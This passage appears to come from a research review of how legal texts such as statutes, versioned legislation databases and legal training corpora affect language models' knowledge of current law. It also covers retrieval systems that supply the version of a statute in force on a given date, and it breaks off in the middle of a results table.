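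The United Kingdom keeps the most detailed record of versions. The same section can differ between parts of the country, so a web address on legislation.gov.uk can include a territory as well as a date. Section 3 of the Dogs Act 1906 stopped applying in England and Wales on 6 April 2008 but is still in force in Scotland. An address without a territory returns both texts, so a model trained on that page could learn a repealed English rule as current law. A request for a whole Act on a given date also returns sections that were not in force then. The XML marks them as "Prospective" or "Repealed", but an extractor that keeps only the text would present them as in force. The site's editors have not yet applied every amendment they know of, and the XML lists the outstanding ones.

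In Norway, the ministry responsible for a law sends the final text to Lovdata, which usually publishes it in the official gazette the same day, according to the Publications Office of the EU. Lovdata also adds each amendment to the consolidated text. It offers national gazette notices since 2001 as XML files in *Norsk Lovtidend, Avdeling I*. The free data includes the current consolidated text but not earlier versions, so a developer who wants the law as it stood in 2015 has to rebuild it from the notices. This process is error-prone. When Nicolaysen had 40 of the *norregel* questions checked, all 40 values agreed, but only 31 of the dates when the values stopped applying agreed.

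The XML files on Germany's free site record the inner structure of each section, and *Bundesrecht* turns them into a corpus of 6,873 laws and regulations. The corpus stores 592,438 smaller units separately, down to sub-letters within a lettered item. Its two main gaps are that it keeps no past versions, so a citation in an old judgment leads to today's text, and that it flattens tables, which occur in 4.6% of its sections.

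The corpus comes with software that finds the text a citation refers to. In a manual check of 433 citations, it found the right text for 94.5%. Accuracy was lowest for citations to individual sentences, at 83.3%. German lawyers cite sentences by number, but the site does not print the numbers, so the software has to count the sentences, and it often miscounted when a list interrupted one. Unnumbered paragraphs may have caused similar trouble for the models that *CLaw* tested on Chinese statutes.

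### One provision in XML

The overtime exemption in section 213(a)(17) of Title 29 shows what the labels can do. This is a simplified version of its XML, with most of the wording cut:

```
<docReleasePoint>119-4</docReleasePoint>
...
<paragraph identifier="/us/usc/t29/s213/a/17">
  <num value="17">(17)</num>
  <chapeau>any employee who is a computer systems analyst, ...
    whose primary duty is—</chapeau>
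  <subparagraph identifier="/us/usc/t29/s213/a/17/A">
    <num value="A">(A)</num>
    <content>the application of systems analysis
      techniques ...;</content>
  </subparagraph>
  ... subparagraphs (B), (C) and (D) ...
  <continuation>who, in the case of an employee who is
    compensated on an hourly basis, is compensated at a rate
    of not less than $27.63 an hour.</continuation>
</paragraph>
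```

The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *United States Legislative Markup* (2013) defines these labels. Each one helps with at least one of the four defects.

| Label | Defect | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| `identifier` | Repetition | Software can recognize copies of the same provision even if their wording differs slightly |
| `identifier` | Fragments | A detached piece still carries its title, section and paragraph |
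| `chapeau` (opening words) | Fragments | Software can attach the opening words to each item in the list |
| `num` and the nesting of the labels | Markup artifacts | The levels survive without any indentation |
| `continuation` (closing words) | Markup artifacts | The pay condition clearly covers all four duties, not just (D) |
| `docReleasePoint` | Old versions | A copy shows the last law that the editors had worked in |

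A program could use the identifier and the release point together to tell that two versions of section 1332(a) are the same provision at two points in time, which near-duplicate removal can't do. It could then keep the newer text or both. It would still have to compare the wording to see whether the section had changed, because the office gives a title a new release point even when most of its sections are the same.

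The format also lets editors attach start and end dates to a single provision. The guide recommends dating the smallest possible unit, because dating a whole section would mean copying all of it whenever one figure changed. It also warns that the dates mark when a version of the text applies, which may differ from when the provision took effect or when Congress repealed it.

The labels can't help a model if they are removed before training. According to the guide, the office should never show the values inside a tag, such as the identifier, in the online or printed Code. Ordinary extraction software keeps only visible words, so it would drop these values. A developer who wanted a model to learn them would have to write them out as text, for example by starting the paragraph with "29 U.S.C. 213(a)(17), as of Public Law 119-4".

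Splitting a law into small units can also create fragments. When *Bundesrecht* looks up number 7 of section 312(2) of the German Civil Code, it gets *Behandlungsverträge nach § 630a* ("treatment contracts under section 630a"). That is accurate but useless alone, because the rule is in the opening words of the subsection, which exempt the listed contracts from most of the Code's consumer protection provisions in that chapter. The corpus stores those words too, so a developer can rejoin them to the fragment.

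### Missing parts of the Constitution

Official sites sometimes publish incomplete legal text by accident. In August 2025, readers noticed that the second half of Article I, section 8, and all of sections 9 and 10 had disappeared from the Constitution Annotated, a Library of Congress website that combines the text of the US Constitution with explanations of court decisions. Section 9 limits the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Some people suspected a political motive.

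The Library of Congress attributed the loss to a coding error and soon restored the text. Its staff had accidentally removed an XML tag while updating the explanations of sections 8 to 10, so the site displayed nothing after the middle of section 8. Tags preserve a provision's structure, but one missing tag can hide pages of text.

The episode probably had no effect on language models, since the web has many complete copies of the Constitution. The same error on the only site that carries a county's ordinances would be much more serious. A crawler that visited during the fault would save an incomplete page with an official address and a recent date, and a deduplication rule that keeps the latest crawl could then discard an older, complete copy.

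### State codes and private publishers

Many American states rely on a company to produce their official code, which involves working each year's amendments into the text, numbering new sections, and summarizing the court decisions that interpret the statutes. A state can grant the company exclusive publishing rights in exchange for this work instead of paying for it. Georgia had such an arrangement with the legal publisher LexisNexis, which wrote the annotations for the official code and had the exclusive right to publish it. In return, LexisNexis limited the price and put the statutes online for free without the annotations.

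Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that publishes government documents, bought the printed volumes of Georgia's official annotated code, scanned them and posted them online. Georgia sued for copyright infringement. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled for the non-profit by five votes to four. Under an old doctrine, judges and legislators can't hold copyright in what they write as part of their official duties. The Court applied this rule to the annotations because their legal author was a state commission that acted as an arm of the legislature, even though LexisNexis wrote them. In dissent, Justice Thomas pointed out that 25 other jurisdictions relied on similar arrangements.

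The majority also explained how the free text can mislead. Someone who read only what Chief Justice Roberts called the "economy-class" version of Georgia's code would find laws that courts had held unconstitutional, with no mention of those rulings. One such law required political candidates to take drug tests. Unlike the other defects, this one occurs even when the wording is complete and current. A model trained on a perfect copy of the free code could recite the drug-testing law accurately and wrongly present it as enforceable.

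The ruling did not require states to publish their codes in any particular way. Companies can still claim copyright in annotations they write on their own account, and their websites can restrict copying through terms of use. In *The KL3M Data Project*, which describes a training corpus of government and other documents, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) warn that breaking such terms may be a breach of contract even where copyright law allows the copying. Developers can avoid this risk by using state legislatures' own sites, where they exist, but they then have to handle up to fifty formats.

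Finland's official legal database, Finlex, is free to use but depends on a commercial database. In *Can Database Rights Prohibit Training AI on Finnish Laws?*, Lindholm (2025) considers whether the rights in that database could prevent developers from training AI on the laws in it.

### Rules for crawlers

Official sites differ in how they treat automated visitors. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) encourages them. Its GovInfo site provides sitemaps of the entire public collection so that crawlers can find every document, according to GPO's *Developer Hub*. GovInfo also offers bulk XML files, including every volume of federal statutes since 1789, arranged in the order Congress passed them, and the annual edition of federal regulations since 1996. According to the *Developer Resources* page of the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), anyone can request regulations through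 its programming interface without registering.

The UK's approach depends on the kind of document. For legislation, the *Legislation API* documentation encourages crawling and bulk use, including commercial use. The National Archives' *Fair Use Policy* limits crawlers to 1,500 requests in five minutes. At that rate, a crawler could fetch each of the site's 300,000 documents once in about 17 hours. But many documents have hundreds of views, one for each section, date and format. Fetching 200 views of each document would take more than four months, so a general crawler will usually collect an arbitrary selection of views. The policy recommends following the site's feeds of new and updated documents instead.

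The National Archives' Find Case Law service forbids search engines to index its court judgments and asks people who need bulk data to get in touch instead of scraping, according to The National Archives' *Terms of use*. Reading, quoting and selling judgments needs no special permission, but The National Archives' *When you need permission* requires a separate, free licence for large-scale computer analysis, which includes training AI. Developers who respect these rules and don't apply for a licence will have to get British judgments from other sites, if at all, so their models may learn more about British statutes than about how courts interpret them.

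Other UK sites have their own rules. *Reuse GOV.UK content* allows scraping of the main government website within its rate limits. The *Fair use policy* of the Gazette, the UK's official journal of public notices, allows automated visits only between 9pm and 7am, at no more than five requests every ten seconds, or a maximum of 18,000 a night.

### Preparing official data for AI

Governments have begun to advise their own agencies on data for AI. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department published guidelines on open data and generative AI. They call for data that software can interpret as well as open, with clear documentation, standard formats and detailed descriptions of each dataset. The UK government published its own guidelines on making official datasets ready for AI in January 2026. Both cover government data in general. Statutes also need a record of when each version was in force,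 which legislation.gov.uk already provides and the German site does not.

Official publishers are also building tools that let models query the law directly. In *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, GPO announced a public preview of a GovInfo server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call outside software. GPO reasons that training a model is slow and expensive, whereas a model that can search GovInfo can find documents newer than its training data. The preview offers basic search and retrieval.

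In early results, similar servers for other federal data improved the accuracy of data retrieval by 95%, according to Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*. This could mean that accuracy almost doubled from a low level. The result is weak evidence about statutes, where a system also has to choose the right version.

The UK government has an experimental service called Lex, which lets AI systems and researchers search legislation from 1267 onwards. It limits each user to 60 requests a minute and 1,000 an hour, and it publishes the whole dataset as weekly bulk files. Some old Acts exist only as scanned PDFs, so Lex used a language model to transcribe them. It labels these transcriptions and warns that nobody has independently checked them. If a developer trained a model on the bulk files and dropped the labels, any transcription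 errors would look like official text.

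## Legal training corpora and what training on them changes

Some developers collect court decisions, statutes and other legal documents from publishers and earlier datasets, clean them, and use them to train models. Their descriptions of the cleaning show which problems are common in legal text. Models trained on these collections score higher on legal benchmarks, but the tests don't separate the effect of cleaner text from that of more legal text.

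### The Pile of Law and SaulLM

Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) built *Pile of Law*, an early large collection of about 256 gigabytes of English-language text from 35 sources, including court opinions, contracts, statutes, regulations and casebooks. They mainly wanted to learn from the law how to filter private and offensive material, since courts already decide which names and details to publish.

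C4's builders used a word list to filter out offensive pages, but judges in discrimination cases often quote the insults in the evidence. The filter could therefore remove an opinion that explains the law on workplace harassment because it quotes what a supervisor said to an employee.

Henderson and colleagues trained one model on the collection, a BERT model, which interprets text but doesn't write answers. It did about as well as smaller models trained on narrower legal text. The result provides little evidence about whether such training helps a model state the law.

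In *SaulLM-7B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) used continued pretraining, which means further pretraining of an existing model on text from one field. They started with Mistral 7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, and gathered 94 billion tokens of legal text. Over half came from an existing dataset, the MultiLegal Pile. US court opinions supplied another 15 billion tokens, the GovInfo site 11 billion, and UK legislation only 190 million.

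Much of this text came from PDFs, and Colombo and colleagues list the artifacts they found:

- page numbers in the middle of sentences
- line numbers
- inconsistent character codes
- broken lines
- long runs of repeated characters, such as dashes

The researchers converted the characters to a standard form and removed repeated spaces and leftover HTML tags. They also trained a small language model on legal text they had inspected by hand, and deleted every paragraph that this model predicted very poorly. Finally, they removed duplicates. These steps left only about 30 billion of the 94 billion tokens. The sources overlapped heavily, so duplicates probably account for much of the loss, but the paper doesn't give separate figures for filtering and deduplication.

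Removing duplicate documents does not remove stock phrases. The most common ten-word sequences in the cleaned corpus were boilerplate from patent disputes, such as "rejected under 35 U.S.C. 103 as being unpatentable over".

The cleaning can introduce errors. The team's chosen standard form, NFKC, replaces special characters with ordinary ones. It turns "4½ percent" into "41⁄2 percent", and a fine of $500 followed by a raised footnote number 2 into "$5002". Deleting single paragraphs can also leave gaps. A fee schedule is hard to predict, so the filter might delete the fees and keep the sentence that introduces them.

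### Official sources on a larger scale

KL3M, which Bommarito and colleagues released in 2025, contains 132 million documents from 16 sources. It keeps each document in its original format, along with its source, licence and a digital fingerprint for checking that the file is unchanged. KL3M's software extracts the text, preferably as Markdown, a simple format that preserves headings and tables. Anyone can extract the text again from the originals if better software appears.

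The standard record has no field for the date when a law was in force, although some sources add other details. The training files contain a reference to the source record, so a model trained on them would see a date only if it appeared in the text itself.

Only a small part of a "legal" corpus may be law, judging by the sizes of its sources. Bommarito and colleagues estimated those sizes by extrapolating from a large sample.

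| Source | Tokens | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings with the US securities regulator | 975 billion | 72% |
| Published court opinions | 16.7 billion | 1.2% |
| UK legislation | 2.1 billion | 0.16% |
| Federal regulations (eCFR) | 139 million | 0.010% |
| United States Code | 70 million | 0.005% |
| All sources | 1,348 billion | 100% |

If a developer used the sources in these proportions, one in every 19,000 training tokens would come from the United States Code. The Code is also split into 69,391 documents with a median length of 360 tokens. If each document is a section, many provisions would be separated from the definitions that apply to them.

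KL3M scores a document's quality by comparing features such as line length, punctuation and repetition with those of good legal text instead of good web text. This suits statutes, which look odd by ordinary standards. One feature is entropy, which measures how varied and unpredictable the words are. Median entropy is 6.57 bits for the United States Code and 6.29 for federal regulations, against 7.82 for patents. A filter that removed repetitive pages by general standards could therefore remove legal codes before most other documents.

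Part of that gap comes from length, because a document with *n* tokens can have an entropy of at most log₂ *n* bits. The median regulation has 206 tokens, so its entropy can be at most 7.7 bits. Short sections would look repetitive under this measure even if they repeated few words.

No measure of this kind can detect outdated law, because the 1990 text of section 1332(a), with its $50,000 threshold, looks as much like good legal text as the current version does.

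*The Common Pile v0.1* describes cleaning its court opinions, regulatory papers and government documents with rules written for each source. The rules remove page numbers, standard opening passages and licence notices. Another filter drops documents with so many improbable words that scanning errors must be widespread. Two documents then count as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams, or runs of 20 consecutive words.

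Under that threshold, the program can keep both versions of a short amended section. A 200-word section has 181 runs of 20 words, and changing one word near the middle alters 20 of them. The two versions share the other 161 runs, or 89%, so both survive. With the five-word runs described earlier, their similarity was 0.95 and a typical program would have dropped one. In any document of more than 219 words, however, changing a single word leaves over 90% of the 20-word runs intact, and the program keeps only one version.

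To compare corpora, the Common Pile's builders trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on their own mixture beat the one trained on KL3M on all seven general tests. KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents and has little of the everyday explanation found on the web, which may be why the model trained on it did worse. None of the tests focused on law, so the KL3M model could still have known more law.

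The builders used similar tests to decide how much of each large source to include. They trained a small model on each source and gave more weight to sources whose models scored well. A source that taught a model a lot of law but little common sense would get a low weight under this method.

### Recent law and "educational" text

In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe three Chinese legal models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They continued pretraining Alibaba's Qwen3 models on about 100 billion tokens, 60% of them legal. Unlike the builders of SaulLM and KL3M, they had an explicit rule to limit old law, keeping legal documents from the past five years and giving priority to provisions still in force.

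A five-year window suits Chinese law well because the Civil Code took effect in January 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage and other subjects. The window excludes most commentary on the repealed statutes, but some old law remains because courts still apply those statutes to many disputes over events before 2021. The window also leaves the model with less legal history. LegalOne-8B was the weakest of the models described earlier at naming the version of a statute in force on a given date, though its small size could also explain that result.

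Li and colleagues applied a second filter to text from the web, using a program that predicts a page's "educational value" on a scale from 0 to 5, and deleted everything below 3. The AI company Hugging Face designed the program to find pages useful for teaching in schools.

Such a program would probably give most raw statutes a low score. A statute doesn't introduce its subject, explain its terms in plain words or give examples, and it is full of cross-references. A law firm's article on the same statute does everything the program rewards. The topic study by Wettig and colleagues offers a little support, since "Crime & Law" pages were less common among the pages that a similar filter rated most educational. But that category covers far more than legal text, so the drop may have nothing to do with statutes.

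LegalOne itself may have lost few statutes this way, because the team applied the score only to web text and also drew on professional legal sources. A developer who used the same threshold on an ordinary web crawl would not have those other sources, so the model would learn the law mainly from explanations. In experiments by Lee, Huang and colleagues, training on explanations helped models answer questions but left them much weaker at recalling the exact wording.

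Two of LegalOne's other filters could also affect statutes. One removes documents shorter than about 200 characters. This would delete many one-sentence rules if the corpus stores each article separately, but it is harmless if each statute is stored whole. The other removes documents with a perplexity above 30 under a general Qwen3 model. Fee tables and lists of chemical names are among the texts most likely to exceed that limit.

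Li and colleagues don't report how many statutes each filter removed. Baack, Biderman and colleagues recommend in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) that dataset builders justify every filtering step and share their code. For legal corpora, a count of the provisions removed at each step would be just as useful.

### Gains on legal benchmarks

SaulLM's results date from early 2024, and far stronger models have since appeared. It was tested on a version of LegalBench with simpler prompts and scored by accuracy averaged across the possible answers. With legal pretraining and fine-tuning on general instructions, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.55 for the best comparable open model, Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. Adding legal instructions to the fine-tuning raised SaulLM's score to 0.61. It did better than that Mistral model at recalling rules, spotting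 issues and interpreting text, but worse at applying a rule to reach a conclusion.

Colombo and colleagues mixed examples of instructions and answers into the legal text they used for continued pretraining, and they suspected that these examples explained much of the gain before fine-tuning.

SaulLM's developers also measured how well the models predicted new legal documents. SaulLM did best overall, with a median perplexity of 8.69, compared with 9.20 for Mistral 7B and 9.74 for Llama 2 7B (lower is better). Llama 2 predicted legislation better than SaulLM did, and the developers suggested that Llama 2's training data may have included more of it. The legislation in the test consisted of bills introduced in Congress after October 2023, many of which presumably amend existing laws, so this result may not apply to consolidated statutes.

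LegalOne allows a cleaner comparison because Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model with and without the legal pretraining. JEC-QA consists of questions from China's national legal qualification exam, and LexEval covers a wider range of legal tasks.

| Model size | JEC-QA, without | JEC-QA, with | LexEval, without | LexEval, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 26.3 | 39.8 | 44.8 | 57.1 |
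| 4 billion | 46.0 | 53.8 | 59.7 | 66.1 |
| 8 billion | 52.6 | 56.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |

The smallest model gained 12 to 14 points and the largest 4 to 5, possibly because larger general models have already learned more law. If so, this kind of training might help today's leading models, which are far larger, only a little on well-known law and more on obscure law.

These gains also have more than one possible cause. The legal pretraining included legal reasoning exercises written by a larger model, and its last phase included all the examples used for fine-tuning. The models in the "with" columns therefore practised answering questions more than the others did. No version of LegalOne used the same legal documents without the filters, so the results don't show whether choosing recent, high-scoring text helped.

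The training also lowered the smallest model's scores on school mathematics problems, from 62.6 to 49.0, and on C-Eval, a broad Chinese knowledge test, from 45.0 to 38.8. The 4-billion-parameter model improved on both. The largest model's mathematics score hardly changed, but its C-Eval score fell from 69.3 to 65.0.

The last stage of LegalOne's training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The first task was to recite a provision from the name of its statute or its article number, and the reward was based on ROUGE, which measures word overlap. This trains the exact skill that closed-book recitation tests measure. LegalOne-8B scored 62.7 on LexEval's memorization tasks, compared with 49.6 for Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B and 62.3 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.

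The reward has the same weakness as the tests, because it barely falls when a recitation adds or drops a "not". Recitation practice is also separate from the quality of the pretraining text, so a developer could use it to strengthen a model's memory of a statute after pretraining on messy text, if the answer key contained the current version.

### More knowledge and less caution

Models that answer more accurately can also be more likely to answer without evidence. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Case Law* using South Korean fire-safety law, where an Act typically leaves the details to a decree, rule or technical standard. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions that each depend on two linked documents, and kept 3,395 after filtering out faulty ones.

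One question concerns "windowless" floors, which need extra fire equipment. A fire-safety decree defines a floor as windowless if its openings make up no more than 1/30 of its floor area, but leaves the method of measuring floor area to a decree under the Building Act. A model given only the fire-safety decree should choose the option saying that it can't answer.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before any legal training. When a model had only the first document, the only answer counted as correct was that the question couldn't be answered.

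| Model | From memory | First document only | Both documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 51.3 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5 | 54.4 | 86.1 |
| Both models after continued pretraining | Higher | Lower | Higher |

Chae and colleagues then continued pretraining both models on legal text. Accuracy rose when the models answered from memory and when they had both documents, but fell when the second document was missing. The pattern was the same for the 32-billion-parameter model, even though its training was much lighter and adjusted only a small part of the network. Chae and colleagues conclude that legal training makes models more fluent and more committed to an answer, but worse at recognizing uncertainty.

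Some of the extra answers marked wrong may be legally correct. A model that learned the Building Act decree during training could remember how to measure floor area and choose the legally correct option. This would break the prompt's instruction to rely only on the documents supplied, but it would not misstate the law. A breakdown of the wrong answers would show whether the models mostly chose the legally correct option, which would mean that training had taught them the law, or spread their answers across the false options, which would mean that it had taught them to guess.

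More guessing could also explain part of the improvement in answering from memory. Before the training, Qwen3-32B declined to answer 13% of those questions. Guessing at random among the four other options would have raised its accuracy by about three points without any new knowledge.

Training on legal text doesn't always change refusals in the same direction. Borealis 2, the Norwegian model, refused more questions than its base model, although its fine-tuning could be the reason. A developer who adds legal text therefore needs to measure refusals as well as accuracy, before and after training.

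### Quoting Canadian statutes

Models can also learn the style of legal quotation without learning the law. Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on questions about Canadian federal legislation and called the result CLeAR-4B. Each training example contained the text of an Act, an invented scenario, a question, and an answer with reasoning by a much larger model. Because the Act was always supplied, the model practised finding and quoting provisions rather than remembering them.

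The team removed repealed Acts, as well as documents under 255 characters, many of which were placeholders noting only that a regulation had been repealed. This makes sense when the documents are used to write questions, but in a pretraining corpus, such a placeholder might be the only text from which the model could learn that the regulation is no longer law.

The test had 195 questions on Acts that did not appear in the fine-tuning examples. Xu and colleagues ran both models with and without the statute and used software to check whether each quotation appeared in the statute. The check allowed for differences in formatting and for quotations that joined passages from separate parts of the Act. The last column shows how many of the sections cited in the larger model's answers were also cited by the smaller model.

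| Model | Statute supplied | Quotations | Found in the statute | Reference sections cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 57 | 78.9% | 57.9% |
| CLeAR-4B | Yes | 344 | 80.2% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 184 | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| CLeAR-4B | No | 273 | 16.8% | 16.5% |

With the statute in the prompt, CLeAR-4B, the fine-tuned model, produced six times as many quotations as the base model, with about the same accuracy. When the statute was not in the prompt, more than four-fifths of CLeAR-4B's quotations were not in the statute. That was a smaller share than the base model's, but CLeAR-4B quoted more often, so it produced more unsupported quotations (about 227, compared with about 178). They were also harder to spot, because CLeAR-4B wrote fluent legal prose while the base model's answers were often incomplete or malformed.

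Even the 16.5% for cited sections probably overstates what the model remembered. In one published example, the scenario mentions section 4(1) of the Act, so a model could earn credit by repeating a number from the question. A language model wrote the reference answers, and no legal expert had finished checking them.

To make LegalOne's fine-tuning data, Li and colleagues had a larger model write out its reasoning using statutes and expert guidance. They then had a model rewrite that reasoning as if it came from memory, removing phrases such as "according to the reference materials", to stop LegalOne from relying on documents that users wouldn't supply. But if an example states a rule that LegalOne hasn't learned, it may also teach LegalOne to state rules confidently without knowing them. The benchmark scores don't show which effect is stronger.

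### An experiment on clean and damaged legal text

No published study seems to have trained models on clean and damaged versions of the same legal text and compared how accurately they state the law. The extraction experiments came closest, but they used general web pages and general tests. SaulLM had no version trained on the uncleaned 94 billion tokens, and the Common Pile comparison was between corpora with different contents.

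The method from Hubble, which inserted chosen texts into a corpus at random, would make the experiment affordable. Researchers could write 2,000 provisions for an imaginary state, modelling them on real ones. Because the state is imaginary, no other page in the corpus would contain the answers, the way law firm articles would for a real statute. Some provisions would need closing words that apply to a whole list, as in the overtime exemption in section 213(a)(17), and others would need tables or amended figures.

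The researchers would assign each provision at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What the corpus contains |
|---|---|
| Clean | The current text with its layout, section number and date |
| Flattened | The same words without line breaks, indentation or table cells |
| Fragmented | Each item on its own, without the opening and closing words |
| Outdated | The clean text plus four times as many copies of an earlier version |

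In the first three groups, every provision would appear the same number of times. With too few copies, the model would learn none of the provisions, and with too many, it might memorize even the damaged ones. Hubble's larger models began to recall inserted facts reliably at around 16 copies in 100 billion tokens, so 4, 16 and 64 copies would be sensible counts to test. At 250 tokens each, 16 copies of all 2,000 provisions come to 8 million tokens, or 0.008% of a corpus that size. The old versions in the outdated group would add another 8 million.

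Random assignment within one corpus means that a single model can supply the whole comparison. With 500 provisions in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups' accuracy is at most

√(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.032

A difference of more than about six percentage points would then be unlikely to arise by chance. Training a second model with the groups swapped would guard against one group happening to get easier provisions.

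A model trained on both groups might learn from the clean provisions how statutes are laid out and use that to repair the flattened ones. Ordinary source code may have had the same effect in the extraction experiment with Python. The researchers would therefore also need to train one model on only clean provisions and another on only flattened ones.

The questions should separately test whether the model can recite, state and apply each provision, first from memory and then with the clean text supplied. As in the Norwegian benchmark, the answers should be sorted into correct, outdated, otherwise wrong and declined. If the model recited flattened provisions well but misjudged whom they cover, lost layout would be the cause. If it gave old figures mainly for provisions in the outdated group, this would show how far old copies displace current law. Similar results across all four groups of provisions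 would suggest that a shortage of legal text matters more than damage to it, and that developers should add more before cleaning it.

A second stage could use real law. KL3M keeps its original files, so researchers could extract the same statutes once carefully and once with ordinary web tools, then continue pretraining a copy of an open model on each version. The results would be harder to interpret because the model's initial training would already have included many of the statutes, but they would show whether better text can still correct what a model learned from worse copies.

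## Answering with the official text supplied

One objection to worrying about the quality of training text is that a model shouldn't answer legal questions from memory. Lawyers look up a statute before they advise on it, even one they know well. A legislature can amend a section after a model's training ends, and cleaner training text wouldn't include the new wording. When a system gives the model the official text, the user can also check the answer against it. On this view, a model only needs its training text to learn how to read legal language, and old or badly converted copies of statutes probably teach that about as well as good ones.

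Most systems that supply the law use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. If the objection is right, supplying the law should greatly help even small models that remember little, and what a model remembers should stop mattering. Experiments on the law of four countries support the first prediction more strongly than the second.

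### Small models and Bangladeshi law

The simplest test puts the right section in the prompt. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with roughly 1 to 5 billion parameters on 150 multiple-choice questions, half in Bangla and half in English. Each prompt contained the section that decides the question and four others from the same act. A model got credit for a question only if it chose the right answer in all four orderings of the options. Random guessing would achieve this 0.4% of the time. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

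| Model | No law supplied | Deciding section and four others | Five sections without the deciding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 27.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 38.7 | 57.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.7 | 68.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57.3 | 76.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 70.0 | 84.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.7 | 94.0 | 79.3 |

Five of the six models gained 14.7 to 19.3 points from the supplied law. When the researchers swapped the section that decided the answer for another from the same act, these five lost 8.0 to 15.3 points, so the gain came largely from having the right section. The smallest Llama model gained 6.7 points when the options stayed in one order, but this gain disappeared when the order changed.

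The scores without the legal text are surprisingly high for such small models. British India enacted all six acts in the test between 1860 and 1908, and India and Pakistan inherited them, so the models may have learned the acts from a large body of text about all three countries. The test was also easy because the prompts that supplied the law always contained the right section. A real system has to find that section first and, if it has changed over time, choose the right version.

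### Filtering German provisions by date

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested the choice of statute version with 312 questions on German law. A language model wrote 697 candidates, and legal reviewers kept those whose answer depends on the version. In one question, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but the current cap is €1.5 million, so a model that applied the current text would wrongly award the full loss.

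The questions include 115 that depend on amendments that took effect after the models' training cutoffs, 113 that need an earlier version of one provision, and 84 that need several provisions, at least one of them in an earlier version. The researchers compared the models' answers from memory alone, with web search, and with each of two retrieval systems. Both retrieval systems extracted the date of the facts from the question and searched only the provisions in force on that date. One found provisions by similarity of meaning, while the other had the model pick them from the statute's table of contents. The table shows the percentage of answers with the right conclusion.

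| Model and type of question | Memory | Web search | Contents list, date filter | Similarity search, date filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, new amendments | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, new amendments | 24 | 63 | 83 | 87 |
| GPT-5.2, one earlier provision | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2, several provisions | 43 | 39 | 62 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one earlier provision | 35 | 64 | 81 | 79 |
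| Claude Opus 4.5, several provisions | 26 | 64 | 79 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, one earlier provision | 37 | 40 | 44 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, several provisions | 27 | 30 | 45 | 39 |

Both retrieval systems beat memory and web search in every row. But many questions have only two possible conclusions, so a model can reach the right one by luck. GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion from memory 40% of the time, yet none of those answers had fully correct reasoning. With retrieval, its reasoning was fully correct in 46% to 50% of answers.

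The memory scores may be too low. The researchers told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient, but gave them none in the memory setting. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions on a single earlier provision, while GPT-5.2 declined one.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the date filter, because the retrieval systems both supplied the law and chose the version. The researchers report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the filter for some of the questions, but they give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

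The web search results are indirect evidence. On questions about earlier law, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the facts dated from after October 2014 than when they were older. There was no significant difference in the other settings. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favour current versions of statutes even when a question concerns the past.

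### Retrieving the wrong version of French tax law

France's standard corporate tax rate under Article 219 of the tax code was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. A search by similarity of meaning can hardly tell these versions apart, and a collection that holds only the current code lacks the earlier rates. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) introduces FiscalQA Pro, a benchmark of 209 questions that ask for a figure on a stated date, to measure this problem, and tests 11 models on it.

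| What the models received | Both article and figure correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% |
| The right article in the version for that date | 99.1% |
| Five articles found by a search system, each in the version for that date | 98.3% |

The two scores are low mostly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They dropped any question that one of the models had answered from memory in four attempts, and all but one of the remaining figures no longer appear in the current text. The scores therefore don't show how often such errors happen in practice.

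The high scores are more informative, because they show that even the weaker models could read the right figure once they had the right version. But this was an easy reading task, since the question usually gave the article number and the answer was always a single figure. Thai court cases are a harder test, because a model has to apply the law to the facts.

### The cost of the current text in Thai cases

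In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) turned 1,670 decisions of three Thai courts into questions. They gave 13 open-weight models each question with the sections of law that the court had relied on, using either the September 2026 wording or the wording on the day of the decision. A panel of three language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use, which gives at most 4 points for a wrong verdict.

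| Model | From memory | Court's sections, current text | Court's sections, text in force |
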